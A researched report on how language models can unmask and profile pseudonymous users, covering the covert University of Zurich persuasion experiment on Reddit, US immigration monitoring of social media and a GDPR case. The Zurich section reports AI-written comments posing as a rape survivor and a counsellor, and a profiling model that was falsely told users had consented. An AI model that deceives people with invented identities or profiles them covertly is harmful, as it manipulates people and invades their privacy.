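Every tenfold increase in the pool of candidates lowers recall by about nine percentage points. If this trend continued, recall would be 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. Nobody has tested pools of either size, and the larger is more than a thousand times the size of the largest pool measured.

An investigator seldom has to consider everyone on a site. If a comment reveals that its author is a nurse in a small town, only a few people could have written it.

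A harder problem is that the right person may not be in the pool at all. In the LinkedIn test, every person had a Hacker News account to find. In real life many people have none, and any account the system gives for them is wrong. As in a search for a rare opinion, precision then depends on how common true matches are:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+\pi M+(1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of people who have a match in the pool. Of those people, the system matches a share $T$ correctly and a share $M$ wrongly. Among people without a match, $F$ is the share for whom the system still gives an answer.

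Suppose $T$ is 50% and $M$ and $F$ are both 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 98%. If only one person in 100 has a match, precision falls to 33%, even though $T$, $M$ and $F$ are unchanged.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about the system's accuracy. Using Reddit histories split by time, they estimate that it could still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match. To do so, it could falsely match only about one in a million of the users without a match. The test included only 5,000 such users, too few to establish an error rate that low. Even if the system falsely matched none of them, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%. The estimate does show that the system can be very cautious.

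### Does practical obscurity still hold?

Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. Since it depends on scattered facts being too much trouble to collect, the cost of profiling one person is the most direct evidence:

| Task | Software | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring up to eight attributes from Reddit comments | $0.04 | $4.30 |
| Building an open-ended profile from tweets | $0.59 | $30 (estimate) |
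| Collecting facts about a named person from the web | under $3 | 18 minutes |
| Finding the name behind an edited profile | $1 to $4 | possibly hours (estimate) |

The tasks differ, so the rows aren't comparable, and the human costs are rough estimates. But in every case an ordinary person could afford the software, and a company or government could afford to run it on thousands of people. Newer models are cheaper and more capable than the ones in these experiments.

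The claim is therefore well supported for people who have spent years mentioning their job, town and education under one username. It is much less certain for people who have been careful, because none of the experiments identified a sample of truly hidden users whose names the researchers could later confirm. A reader commenting on *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, suggested that little has changed for people who already had powerful enemies and took precautions. In this view, the people newly at risk are those nobody would have paid an investigator to find. This fits the evidence better than the broader claim that pseudonyms no longer give meaningful protection.

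Even careful users may be identifiable by their writing style. In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Ben Werdmüller describes how the writer Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 125 words of an unpublished essay, and the model listed her as the most likely author. Werdmüller then tried a few paragraphs of his own, from an account not connected to him, and the model named him too, citing his usual subjects as well as his style. Both writers have published a great deal under their own names, and two successes are weak evidence about how often the model would fail or whether it could recognise someone who has published nothing.

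Someone who isn't identified on the first attempt may still be identified later, because their posts usually stay online and anyone can try again with a better model for a few dollars.

Automated identification creates a different risk for people who never wrote the posts. Suppose that software infers the right party for 80% of accounts and finds the right name for 90%, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Of every 100 accounts, only 72 would be matched with both the right name and the right party, and 10 would be attributed to someone who had nothing to do with them. Checking the names by hand could take far longer than producing them, so anyone who chose the software to save money has little incentive to check.

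## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit users

Most of the profiling experiments ended once a model had produced a profile, but one team used profiles to try to change people's minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team, whose plans an ethics committee at the University of Zurich had reviewed, secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. For about a third of the posts the team answered, a language model first inferred personal details, including political orientation, from the poster's history. Comments personalised with these details persuaded people about as often as comments written without them.

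### How the experiment worked

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the opinion. A poster who reconsiders because of a comment gives its writer a "delta", and the researchers measured persuasion by counting deltas.

The researchers have not made their names public, but they described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models writing the reply received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the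 community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers say that one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

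The researchers don't report in the abstract whether the inferred details were correct. Lee and colleagues inferred political party well from a similar amount of text, but they studied people active in partisan forums, and the party of many r/changemyview users may be harder to infer.

The researchers did not ask the users for consent, but according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about privacy.

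### How persuasive the comments were

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They left out the 583 that were no longer online by the end, and based their results on the other 478:

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval | Regular users with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
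| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

The human baseline is the share of direct replies that led to a delta at any point in the discussion that followed. "Regular users" are people who had posted at least 30 comments in the forum in the year before the experiment.

The personalised comments did only 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones. If the three conditions were equal in size, each had about 159 posts, and the 95% interval for the difference is

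$$0.180-0.168\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.180\times0.820+0.168\times0.832}{159}}\approx0.012\pm0.083$$

The true effect of the profile could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 10. The researchers would have needed about 16,000 posts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 1.2 points. They also supplied all five personal details together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of knowing someone's politics.

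The advantage over human commenters is much too large to be chance, but it is hard to interpret. More than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis, and people who delete a post may be less likely to have changed their minds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is a success rate of about 8%, roughly half the average of the three conditions, but the totals probably include comments on deleted posts and comments that Reddit had hidden. A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change of attitude, since a poster can award one for a good point about a detail, and nobody asked the posters later what they thought.

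Some of the comments also relied on invented identities, including those of a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a language model classify 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity such as a profession or an ethnicity, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience. Earlier research found that most human-written counter-arguments in the forum make no claim to authority. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from false testimony rather than better arguments.

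The released comments aren't labelled by condition, so they don't show whether the invented identities came from the personalised condition. If the conditions were about equal in size, 43% is too many to have come from that condition alone.

The abstract reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. However, Ho's Washington Post article, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts, and that within two weeks Reddit's own systems had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users, while the other 13 continued.

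### Approval, complaint and withdrawal

The Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the planned study in April 2024, as one of four in a project on reducing political polarisation. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media, it advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow all of Reddit's rules. The researchers described the study as approved, while the university says the committee's assessments are recommendations and not legally binding.

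The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its reply before informing users on 26 April. They wrote in their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that the forum banned undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission if asked. They also said that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

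The moderators asked the university to apologize publicly, review how the study had gained approval, and recommend against publication. The committee told them that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, so it thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

Two days after the announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. They at first defended the experiment but later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

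It remains unclear who was responsible for the experiment. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university holds the researchers responsible because the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

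The university promised an internal investigation, stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced the outcome of the investigation or the legal demands.

The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guide for applicants, dates from five months after the scandal and doesn't mention online communities. It still allows group applications, which researchers can submit before they have settled the details and which can cover several studies for up to four years. The moderators had complained about this provision. Researchers must apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist of ethical risks into a "yes", and they judge that for themselves.

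### Whether users had to consent

The researchers argued that r/changemyview was an ethical place for the test because its users ask for arguments against their views. They also argued that the test had to be secret because people who consent to an experiment know that someone may be trying to persuade them, whereas the targets of a real influence campaign do not. They described their 10 to 15 comments a day as negligible in a forum that receives about 7,000.

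The moderators replied that people come to the forum to debate with other people. Users had agreed to hear counter-arguments, but not to have software search their histories for personal details that might make those arguments more effective. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first, but could not accept "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data".

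Posts being public is a fairly good justification for reading them, a weaker one for profiling the people who wrote them, and no justification for experimenting on those people. Guidance varies even on reading. The University of Münster advises researchers to get active consent before including people in a study, even if the data are freely accessible. It treats anonymised analysis of many people's public posts as a borderline case and rules out storing identifiable data, including nicknames, without consent.

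Common practice is looser. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of research using Reddit data, in which only 13.9% of the studies mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Some of the others may have had an ethics review without mentioning it.

Users don't agree on where the limits are either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people about online profiling and found them divided on whether it invades privacy. The survey covered profiling by strangers in general, not by researchers, so it is only a rough guide to what Reddit users expect. The angry comments under the moderators' announcement are no better a guide, since people who didn't mind had little reason to comment.

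The guidance on experiments is clearer. Most codes allow some deception, because people behave differently when they know what a researcher is testing. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview in a Swiss research magazine, sets out conditions for doing research without consent: no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth the intrusion, and the researchers tell participants what happened as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs permission from whoever runs it, just as research in a school needs permission from the school.

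The Zurich researchers did not meet the last condition. Secrecy is a poor excuse, because they could have asked the moderators privately without alerting users. The moderators would probably have refused, but that did not justify the researchers' decision not to ask.

The researchers also did not adequately inform people afterwards. The Zurich guide requires researchers to explain a deception to participants immediately after collecting the data, and to get each person's written consent to use data collected covertly. The 2024 rules may have been different, but users heard about this experiment from the moderators more than a month after it ended, when the researchers had already drafted their results.

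The delay matters because people may have believed what the accounts told them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for conspiracy theories and found that a later correction could reverse the effect. Someone persuaded by an invented rape survivor's story got no such correction for weeks or months.

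It is more debatable whether another method could have answered the question, because the Zurich researchers had identified a real gap in the evidence. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without posting anything. This avoids deceiving anyone, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. Laboratory studies with consent can measure changes of mind, but their participants usually know they are there to discuss politics.

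A later experiment came close to filling this gap without using unsuspecting members of a forum. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot and answer regular surveys. The participants had signed up and were paid, so they presumably knew they were in a study. They did not know that the chatbot would argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

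This design still involves deception, and people paid to use a chatbot may not behave like people arguing on Reddit. But the design weakens the claim that researchers can study covert persuasion only on people who have never agreed to take part in research.

### Whether a profile makes persuasion stronger

Microtargeting is the use of personal data to choose a political message for each recipient. Cambridge Analytica promised its clients a version of this, and language models make it cheaper because they can write a different message for each person. It is less certain whether microtargeting works better than giving everyone the same strong argument.

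The best-known evidence that personalisation makes language models more persuasive comes from a randomised trial by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024). As Jaidka and Ahmed summarise it, people who debated a language model that had personal information about them changed their views more than people who debated a human. The model's advantage was smaller without that information. The Zurich researchers cited this trial as a reason to expect personalisation to help, but they found almost no difference between their personalised and generic comments.

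The setting may explain this, because people in r/changemyview begin by stating their opinion and their reasons for it, which is most of what somebody needs to write a good reply. Knowing that the poster is probably a progressive man in his thirties may not help much more. A profile could be more useful to a persuader who doesn't yet know what the other person thinks. The profiles may also have been wrong, and with so few posts the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

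More recent research attributes the persuasiveness of language models mainly to their supplying more information faster than people do, which requires no profile of the reader. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their topics and researched them in advance. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length.

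If information is what persuades people, a campaign would gain more from a better model than from the posting histories of the people it contacts. But Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with humans and didn't compare messages written with and without a profile, so their result doesn't rule out an extra benefit from personalisation.

That benefit may also depend on the issue. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tappin and colleagues in which targeted and randomly chosen messages about universal basic income both changed opinions. On an immigration policy, only the targeted messages had a clear effect. Many people already have settled views on immigration, so an argument that suits one person may put off another.

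In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot had each participant's position from a survey and argued the opposite case for eight weeks. Attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Among people who had used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

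The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation, since knowing a person's opinion was of little use when they wanted help with something unrelated, such as a recipe. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard about basic income from the chatbot. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%.

Users of r/changemyview, by contrast, choose the subject themselves and ask for opposing arguments. The Zurich accounts could therefore try to persuade them openly, although they hid who was writing. In this respect the experiment resembles the single open conversation more than the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and its high success rates probably don't carry over to people who haven't asked to have their minds changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally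 that the large effects found in studies have yet to appear in real politics.

None of these experiments tested using inferred attitudes to choose whom to approach, which may be their most valuable use. A campaign with a limited budget could use posting histories to find people who seem undecided, or who already talk about its issue, and send them all the same message instead of personalising it. Recipients would have no way to tell that a model had analysed their old posts.

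## Monitoring of social media by US immigration authorities

An immigration authority that selects people by their posts can send agents to their homes or revoke their visas, which is more serious than the messages a campaign might send. Since early 2025, US agencies have drawn up several plans for reading public posts, and have paid for at least one, to find threats, people to arrest and unwelcome opinions. Procurement documents describe what the agencies wanted in some detail, but contain much less about the software. No agency appears to have published figures on how often its judgements are wrong.

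### What ICE asked for and what it bought

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, plans to monitor posts for criticism as well as threats. Customs and Border Protection, which is also part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was already watching public posts for threats to its staff and buildings in 2019, according to a notice reproduced in *New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security* (2019).

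An undated statement of objectives that ICE wrote for potential contractors was public by February 2025. In it, ICE said that online threats had grown over two years into physical attacks on its facilities and its employees' homes. It wanted a contractor to monitor all social media activity in real time, connect a person's accounts on different platforms, locate people and recover deleted messages. It also asked for "psychological profiles", without explaining what they should contain. The contractor was to send a report every day, even if there was nothing to report, and to count negative references to ICE as well as threats.

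ICE marked a later version, called a performance work statement, as final on 28 May 2025. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the statement named nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, and called for the contractor to rate posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative. The contractor would also assess individual users, tracking their emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months.

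A week later, in a notice titled *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025), ICE invited small businesses to describe what they could offer. On 22 September it chose Amivero, a Virginia company, over 15 other bidders. The order is worth up to $8.19 million over three years, of which ICE has committed $3.4 million. The contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff. HigherGov's contract-tracking page, *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services*, describes the work as a follow-on to an existing contract, so ICE was probably paying for some monitoring of this kind before 2025.

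On 1 December 2026, The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'*. They compared the work statement with ICE's privacy impact assessment of August 2025. The law requires such an assessment when an agency handles personal information in a new way. In it, ICE authorised two of its units, Homeland Security Investigations and the Office of Professional Responsibility, to monitor public posts continuously. The Office of Professional Responsibility usually investigates misconduct by ICE's own employees.

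The psychological profiles and the reports of criticism come from the instructions to contractors, while the advice on opting out comes from the privacy assessment. In the assessment, ICE wrote that people can prevent monitoring only "by not posting material online" or by limiting who can see their posts, and that it would not directly notify the people whose information it captured. Neither step does much about posts that a contractor has already copied.

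Most of the evidence on how ICE uses the service comes from journalists. YAC News cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found contractors write daily reports and compile dossiers on people they flag. The dossiers list a person's workplace, Social Security number, vehicle registration and criminal history where the contractors can find them. This closely matches what ICE requested in the statement of objectives.

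ICE has also planned to search social media for people it already intends to arrest. Its October 2025 draft, *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract*, described teams of contractors in Vermont and California who would look for a person's address, car or employer and, if necessary, for information about relatives, friends and colleagues. Analysts in California would work around the clock, and the target for the most urgent cases was 30 minutes. The draft was a plan, not a purchase. Its purpose was to find people rather than infer their attitudes, but an analyst who reads a family's posts for an address will also see their opinions.

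### Reviewing the posts of visa holders

The State Department, which issues visas, and DHS also examine posts when deciding who may enter or stay in the country. Officials have described part of this publicly. Stephen Miller, a White House adviser, wrote in July 2025 that officials were "working continuously" to identify foreigners who "espouse hatred for America or its people" and to revoke or deny their visas. A month later, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that handles work permits, asylum and naturalisation, announced that it would consider anti-Americanism when judging applications.

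Both statements appear in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the main court filing of three labour unions that are suing the two departments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is one of the organisations representing the unions. The unions allege that the government uses automated tools to search the posts of millions of people, mainly visa holders and permanent residents, for views it dislikes. Their list of those views, which they base on officials' public statements, includes criticism of the United States, what the government regards as antisemitism, and comments making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

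The list also includes "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture or institutions. Such an attitude is much harder to establish than a remark, because someone who posts that American healthcare is a disgrace may despise the country or may like it enough to want it to work better.

In February 2026, the Trump administration approved a plan by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to collect social media account names from people applying to change their immigration status, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Will Collect Social Media Handles from Legal Immigrants* (2026). The approval lasts one year. Applicants who comply link their real names to their accounts, so USCIS doesn't need software to identify the person behind a pseudonym.

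### Which programmes use language models

Language models could do much of this work, but there is little direct evidence that they do:

| Programme | Status | Evidence of AI | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE monitoring of threats and criticism | Bought in September 2025, reportedly in use | Journalists describe it as an AI tool | Presumed |
| ICE searches for people to arrest | Draft from October 2025 | ICE asked companies how they would use AI | Presumed, if the plan goes ahead |
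| Review of visa holders' posts | Officials have announced it | The unions allege it | Presumed |
| USCIS collection of account names | Approved in February 2026 for one year | The unions allege that it supports the same review | Presumed |

Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, reports that the investigators counted ICE's programme among thousands of AI tools in use across federal agencies. But the term "AI" covers everything from simple software that scores the mood of a sentence to the latest language models, and ICE's own documents don't make clear which kind the programme uses. In the statement of objectives, ICE wrote that it would not control how the contractor did the work. It also listed Vine, a video app that had closed years earlier, among the sites to be covered, so parts of the text are probably older than ChatGPT.

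Reader Supported News' *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down* reports that ICE asked companies how they might use AI for the arrest plan. ICE also pays for other tools that gather social media data. Brewminate's *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media* describes Penlink software that combines social media with location data, which Homeland Security Investigations is to use in cases of organised crime, trafficking and terrorism. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* records that in January 2026 ICE asked advertising technology companies how their data could support investigations. This was a request for information and doesn't show that ICE bought anything.

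The old technique of rating posts as positive, neutral or negative can confuse mood with stance. It could give the same negative rating to a post mourning someone who died in ICE custody and one mourning a murdered ICE agent. A language model would be more likely to tell them apart. It could also read someone's entire history at little cost, which would make it easier to profile people who have never threatened anybody.

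### Threats and criticism

DHS says the ICE programme is meant to protect its officers. It has denied conducting mass surveillance and called allegations that it is trying to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE". YAC News reports that the department has cited a 1,300% increase in assaults on officers and an 8,000% increase in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office, but would not give the annual number of death threats when asked. An 8,000% increase, or 81 times as many, could be a rise from 2 threats to 162 or from 200 to 16,200, which would justify very different amounts of monitoring.

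Threats against officials are a real problem, and finding them requires reading posts. The First Amendment protects angry and insulting criticism of the government but not true threats, which are roughly serious statements that the speaker intends to commit violence. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer who also served under President Biden, told the Monitor that threats to agents could not justify "wholesale monitoring and collection of personal information". Jeramie Scott of the privacy group EPIC said ICE appeared to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes.

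The contract documents give these critics a good argument, because searching for threats doesn't obviously require counting negative references. ICE could reply that growing hostility may be an early sign of violence, but an overall count would be enough to detect a rise in hostility without tracking individual users' emotions.

In the statement of objectives, ICE limited contractors to publicly accessible sources when searching social media and barred them from interacting with the people whose posts they read. According to YAC News, ICE wrote in the privacy assessment that its tools search for threat-based keywords. But in the statement of objectives, ICE also asked for the ability to determine which websites someone had visited before making a threat, which public posts wouldn't normally reveal.

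In one disputed case described by Maxwell, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, while she was working at a polling site in June 2026. They gave her a written warning about a post that identified the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete the post and sign the warning. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not been charged, and has requested the evidence behind the warning.

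The government can also identify critics without relying on inference. According to the Monitor, the government has ordered social media companies to reveal users' identities in hundreds of cases. DHS says the subpoenas came from investigations into threats and the publication of officers' personal details. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Wall Street Journal that the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and "nothing that comes close to true threats". Neither account is enough to establish what is typical, because Regan has seen only some of the cases and DHS has not published the rest.

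### Why most flags would be wrong

The false alarms that come with any search for a rare opinion multiply at a government's scale. Suppose that an agency scans 1,000,000 accounts, that 1% of their owners hold the attitude it is looking for, and that its system is right 90% of the time both for people who hold the attitude and for people who don't. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 who hold it. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990,000, which is 99,000 people. The share of flags that are right is

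$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+99{,}000}\approx 8\%$$

An accuracy of 90% is probably generous, because GPT-4o did worse than that at guessing which of two parties Reddit users supported, even when they were active partisans. The share of false flags is also much higher when the target is rarer. If only ten of the million people intended violence, the same system would flag about 100,000 people, including nine of those ten.

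An agency can increase the share of flags that are right by narrowing the search first. If 20% of the people selected by a keyword filter held the attitude, 69% of the flags would be right. ICE's use of keywords might therefore help, depending on how well the keywords are chosen. The review of visa holders is closer to the original example, because it selects people by their immigration status rather than by anything suspicious they wrote.

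A second check also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Another test that was 90% accurate would leave 8,100 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so 45% would be correct. But a second model may well misread the same sarcastic post in the same way. Human review is better in principle, but slow. At half an hour per flag, 15 people sharing the 108,000 flags would each need 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

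A flag may also lead to more surveillance before anyone has confirmed it. In the statement of objectives, ICE asked the contractor to supply a person's name, addresses, employer, vehicle and criminal record within 24 hours of a request. If this information was incomplete, the contractor was to provide whatever it could find, including possible relatives and associates. ICE also wanted the contractor to keep monitoring people with earlier "adverse findings" and analyze their links to other possible threats, so a mistake about one person could lead to scrutiny of their friends.

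Investigating someone who was wrongly flagged can turn up material that seems to confirm the flag. Among the signs that someone might carry out a threat, ICE listed pictures of weapons and "empathy or affiliation" with a group that has violent tendencies. A deer hunter who has cursed ICE and posted hunting photos would look dangerous in such a file, although neither the curse nor the photos are evidence of a plan. Nobody tells the hunter about the file, so there is little chance of correcting it.

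Even the 9,000 people whom the system flagged correctly may have done nothing wrong, since holding an attitude that the government dislikes is not a crime. Better software would reduce the number of false flags, but it would also find more people who hold the lawful opinions the government is looking for.

### What the courts have decided

The unions sued in New York on 16 October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and asked the court to stop both the alleged surveillance and the use of posts already collected. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on 1 October 2026 (EFF, 2026), so the case is going ahead. The ruling does not establish that the programme exists as the unions describe it, or that it is illegal.

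A central dispute was whether the unions had standing, meaning a real injury that entitles them to sue. Standing is a common obstacle to challenging surveillance, because someone who has never been arrested or questioned may struggle to show any harm. In their brief of April 2026, the unions argued that their members had suffered injuries including discrimination against their viewpoints, threats from officials, and the loss of speech they had a right to hear. They also objected to demands that people disclose their accounts and make them public. Someone who must keep an account public can't opt out by limiting who sees it, which is one of the two ways of opting out that ICE describes.

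Other cases concern what the government may do to people because of their speech. In July 2026, Judge James Boasberg in Washington blocked a policy of denying visas to, or deporting, foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech on social media, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). In August, Judge Noël Wise in California ruled in favour of Stanford University's student newspaper and found the administration's policies of deporting foreign students over their speech unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

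A similar challenge by the American Association of University Professors has reached a federal appeals court, where the government filed its *Response and Reply* on 29 October 2026. If higher courts uphold rulings like these, the government will have less power to punish people for the opinions it finds, but the rulings don't by themselves stop officials from reading public posts or keeping records of them.

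### Whether people post less when they are watched

The unions say that the threat of surveillance has silenced their members. In the complaint, they describe people who have deleted accounts, made them private or stopped posting about politics, including US citizens who fear drawing attention to relatives from abroad. Some members have also withdrawn from leadership roles, and some potential members have decided not to join.

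The evidence includes a survey of union members. EFF reports that respondents who changed their social media activity most often did so around content criticizing the Trump administration or its policies. Many respondents also changed what they did offline, for example by going to fewer rallies or not publicly identifying with the union. One decided not to report a claim of unpaid wages.

The survey is decent evidence that some people have censored themselves, but it can't show how many. The respondents belong to unions that are suing the government, and members who had changed their behaviour may have been more likely to answer. The survey also relied on self-reports rather than counts of posts. The result matters to the lawsuit too, because the unions' standing to sue depends partly on showing that speech was chilled.

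The survey also cannot separate the effect of being watched from the fear of being detained or deported. Members had heard officials threaten to deport people for their opinions, and had seen some of those people detained. The Stanford newspaper said in its own case that some international students were afraid to speak out because of the deportation threat, according to CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*. People might react much less to monitoring by an agency that had no power over them.

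A stronger study would count political posts by visa holders and by similar US citizens, before and after the government announced its reviews. If only the visa holders posted less, surveillance and the threat of deportation would be the likely causes. To separate their effects, researchers would need to study people who knew about the monitoring but faced no risk of deportation, such as citizens who learn that ICE counts negative references to itself. Such a study would also pose a privacy risk, because it would compile the posting histories of people trying not to be noticed.

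## European law on inferred political opinions

The American lawsuits mainly concern what a government may do to people because of their opinions. European data protection law applies earlier, by restricting who may record or infer political opinions. Its main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on 25 May 2018. Less than three months later, a small Belgian non-profit broke it while studying the politics of Twitter users.

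### The EU DisinfoLab case

In July 2018, Le Monde revealed that Alexandre Benalla, an aide to the French president, had beaten a protester. The affair prompted an unusually large number of tweets, many of them from a few very active accounts. EU DisinfoLab, which researches disinformation, wanted to know whether these accounts belonged to ordinary activists or pointed to a more organised effort.

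Nicolas Vanderbiest, one of its founders, did much of the work as a volunteer, using commercial software to collect public tweets. The study drew on data about 55,000 users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four communities. One was close to the conservative Republicans, one to the National Rally and one to the left-wing France Unbowed. The fourth mixed the media with President Macron's party. The France Unbowed group included some acknowledged false positives.

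Critics of an early version of the analysis demanded to see the evidence. On 5 August, Vanderbiest tweeted a link to spreadsheets of the underlying data. EU DisinfoLab put more files online on 7 August, the day before it published the study. The files contained usernames, some real names, and users' descriptions of themselves, some of which mentioned their religion or sexual orientation. One file labelled people as sympathetic to Russia. More than 240 people complained, most of them to the French regulator, CNIL.

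In *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200, and reprimanded both. It had first proposed only a warning and a reprimand, but CNIL objected that the number of complaints and the sensitivity of the data warranted a fine. The authority kept the amounts low because it was dealing with a small non-profit and an individual, who had apologised and destroyed the data within weeks. It also held against EU DisinfoLab that it had sent inspectors undated compliance documents and only later admitted that they hadn't existed at the time of the study.

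### Research and journalism

The GDPR relaxes some duties for researchers and journalists, and EU DisinfoLab claimed to be doing both kinds of work. The authority judged the study and the release of the files separately:

| Exemption claimed | For the study | For releasing the files |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Accepted: no need to inform people in advance | Refused |
| Research | Refused | Refused |

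Anyone who collects personal data from a third party such as Twitter must normally tell the people concerned. The authority accepted that warning them could have ruined the study, and that a person doesn't need to be a professional journalist to rely on the exemption for journalism. It was stricter about research, where anyone who doesn't inform people individually must offer other safeguards, including a public explanation of how they handle the data. EU DisinfoLab had none, and the authority didn't consider its press interviews about the coming study an adequate substitute.

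The journalism exemption excused only the failure to inform people. The authority still found that EU DisinfoLab should have assessed the risks before it began, because it was profiling people's politics on a large scale. EU DisinfoLab had also stored the files insecurely, left the usernames in them and failed to report the leak.

The authority did not rule that classifying people by their politics was illegal in itself, and it did not explain which exception to the GDPR's ban on processing political opinions had allowed the classification. Researchers can therefore learn much more from the case about what they may publish than about what they may infer.

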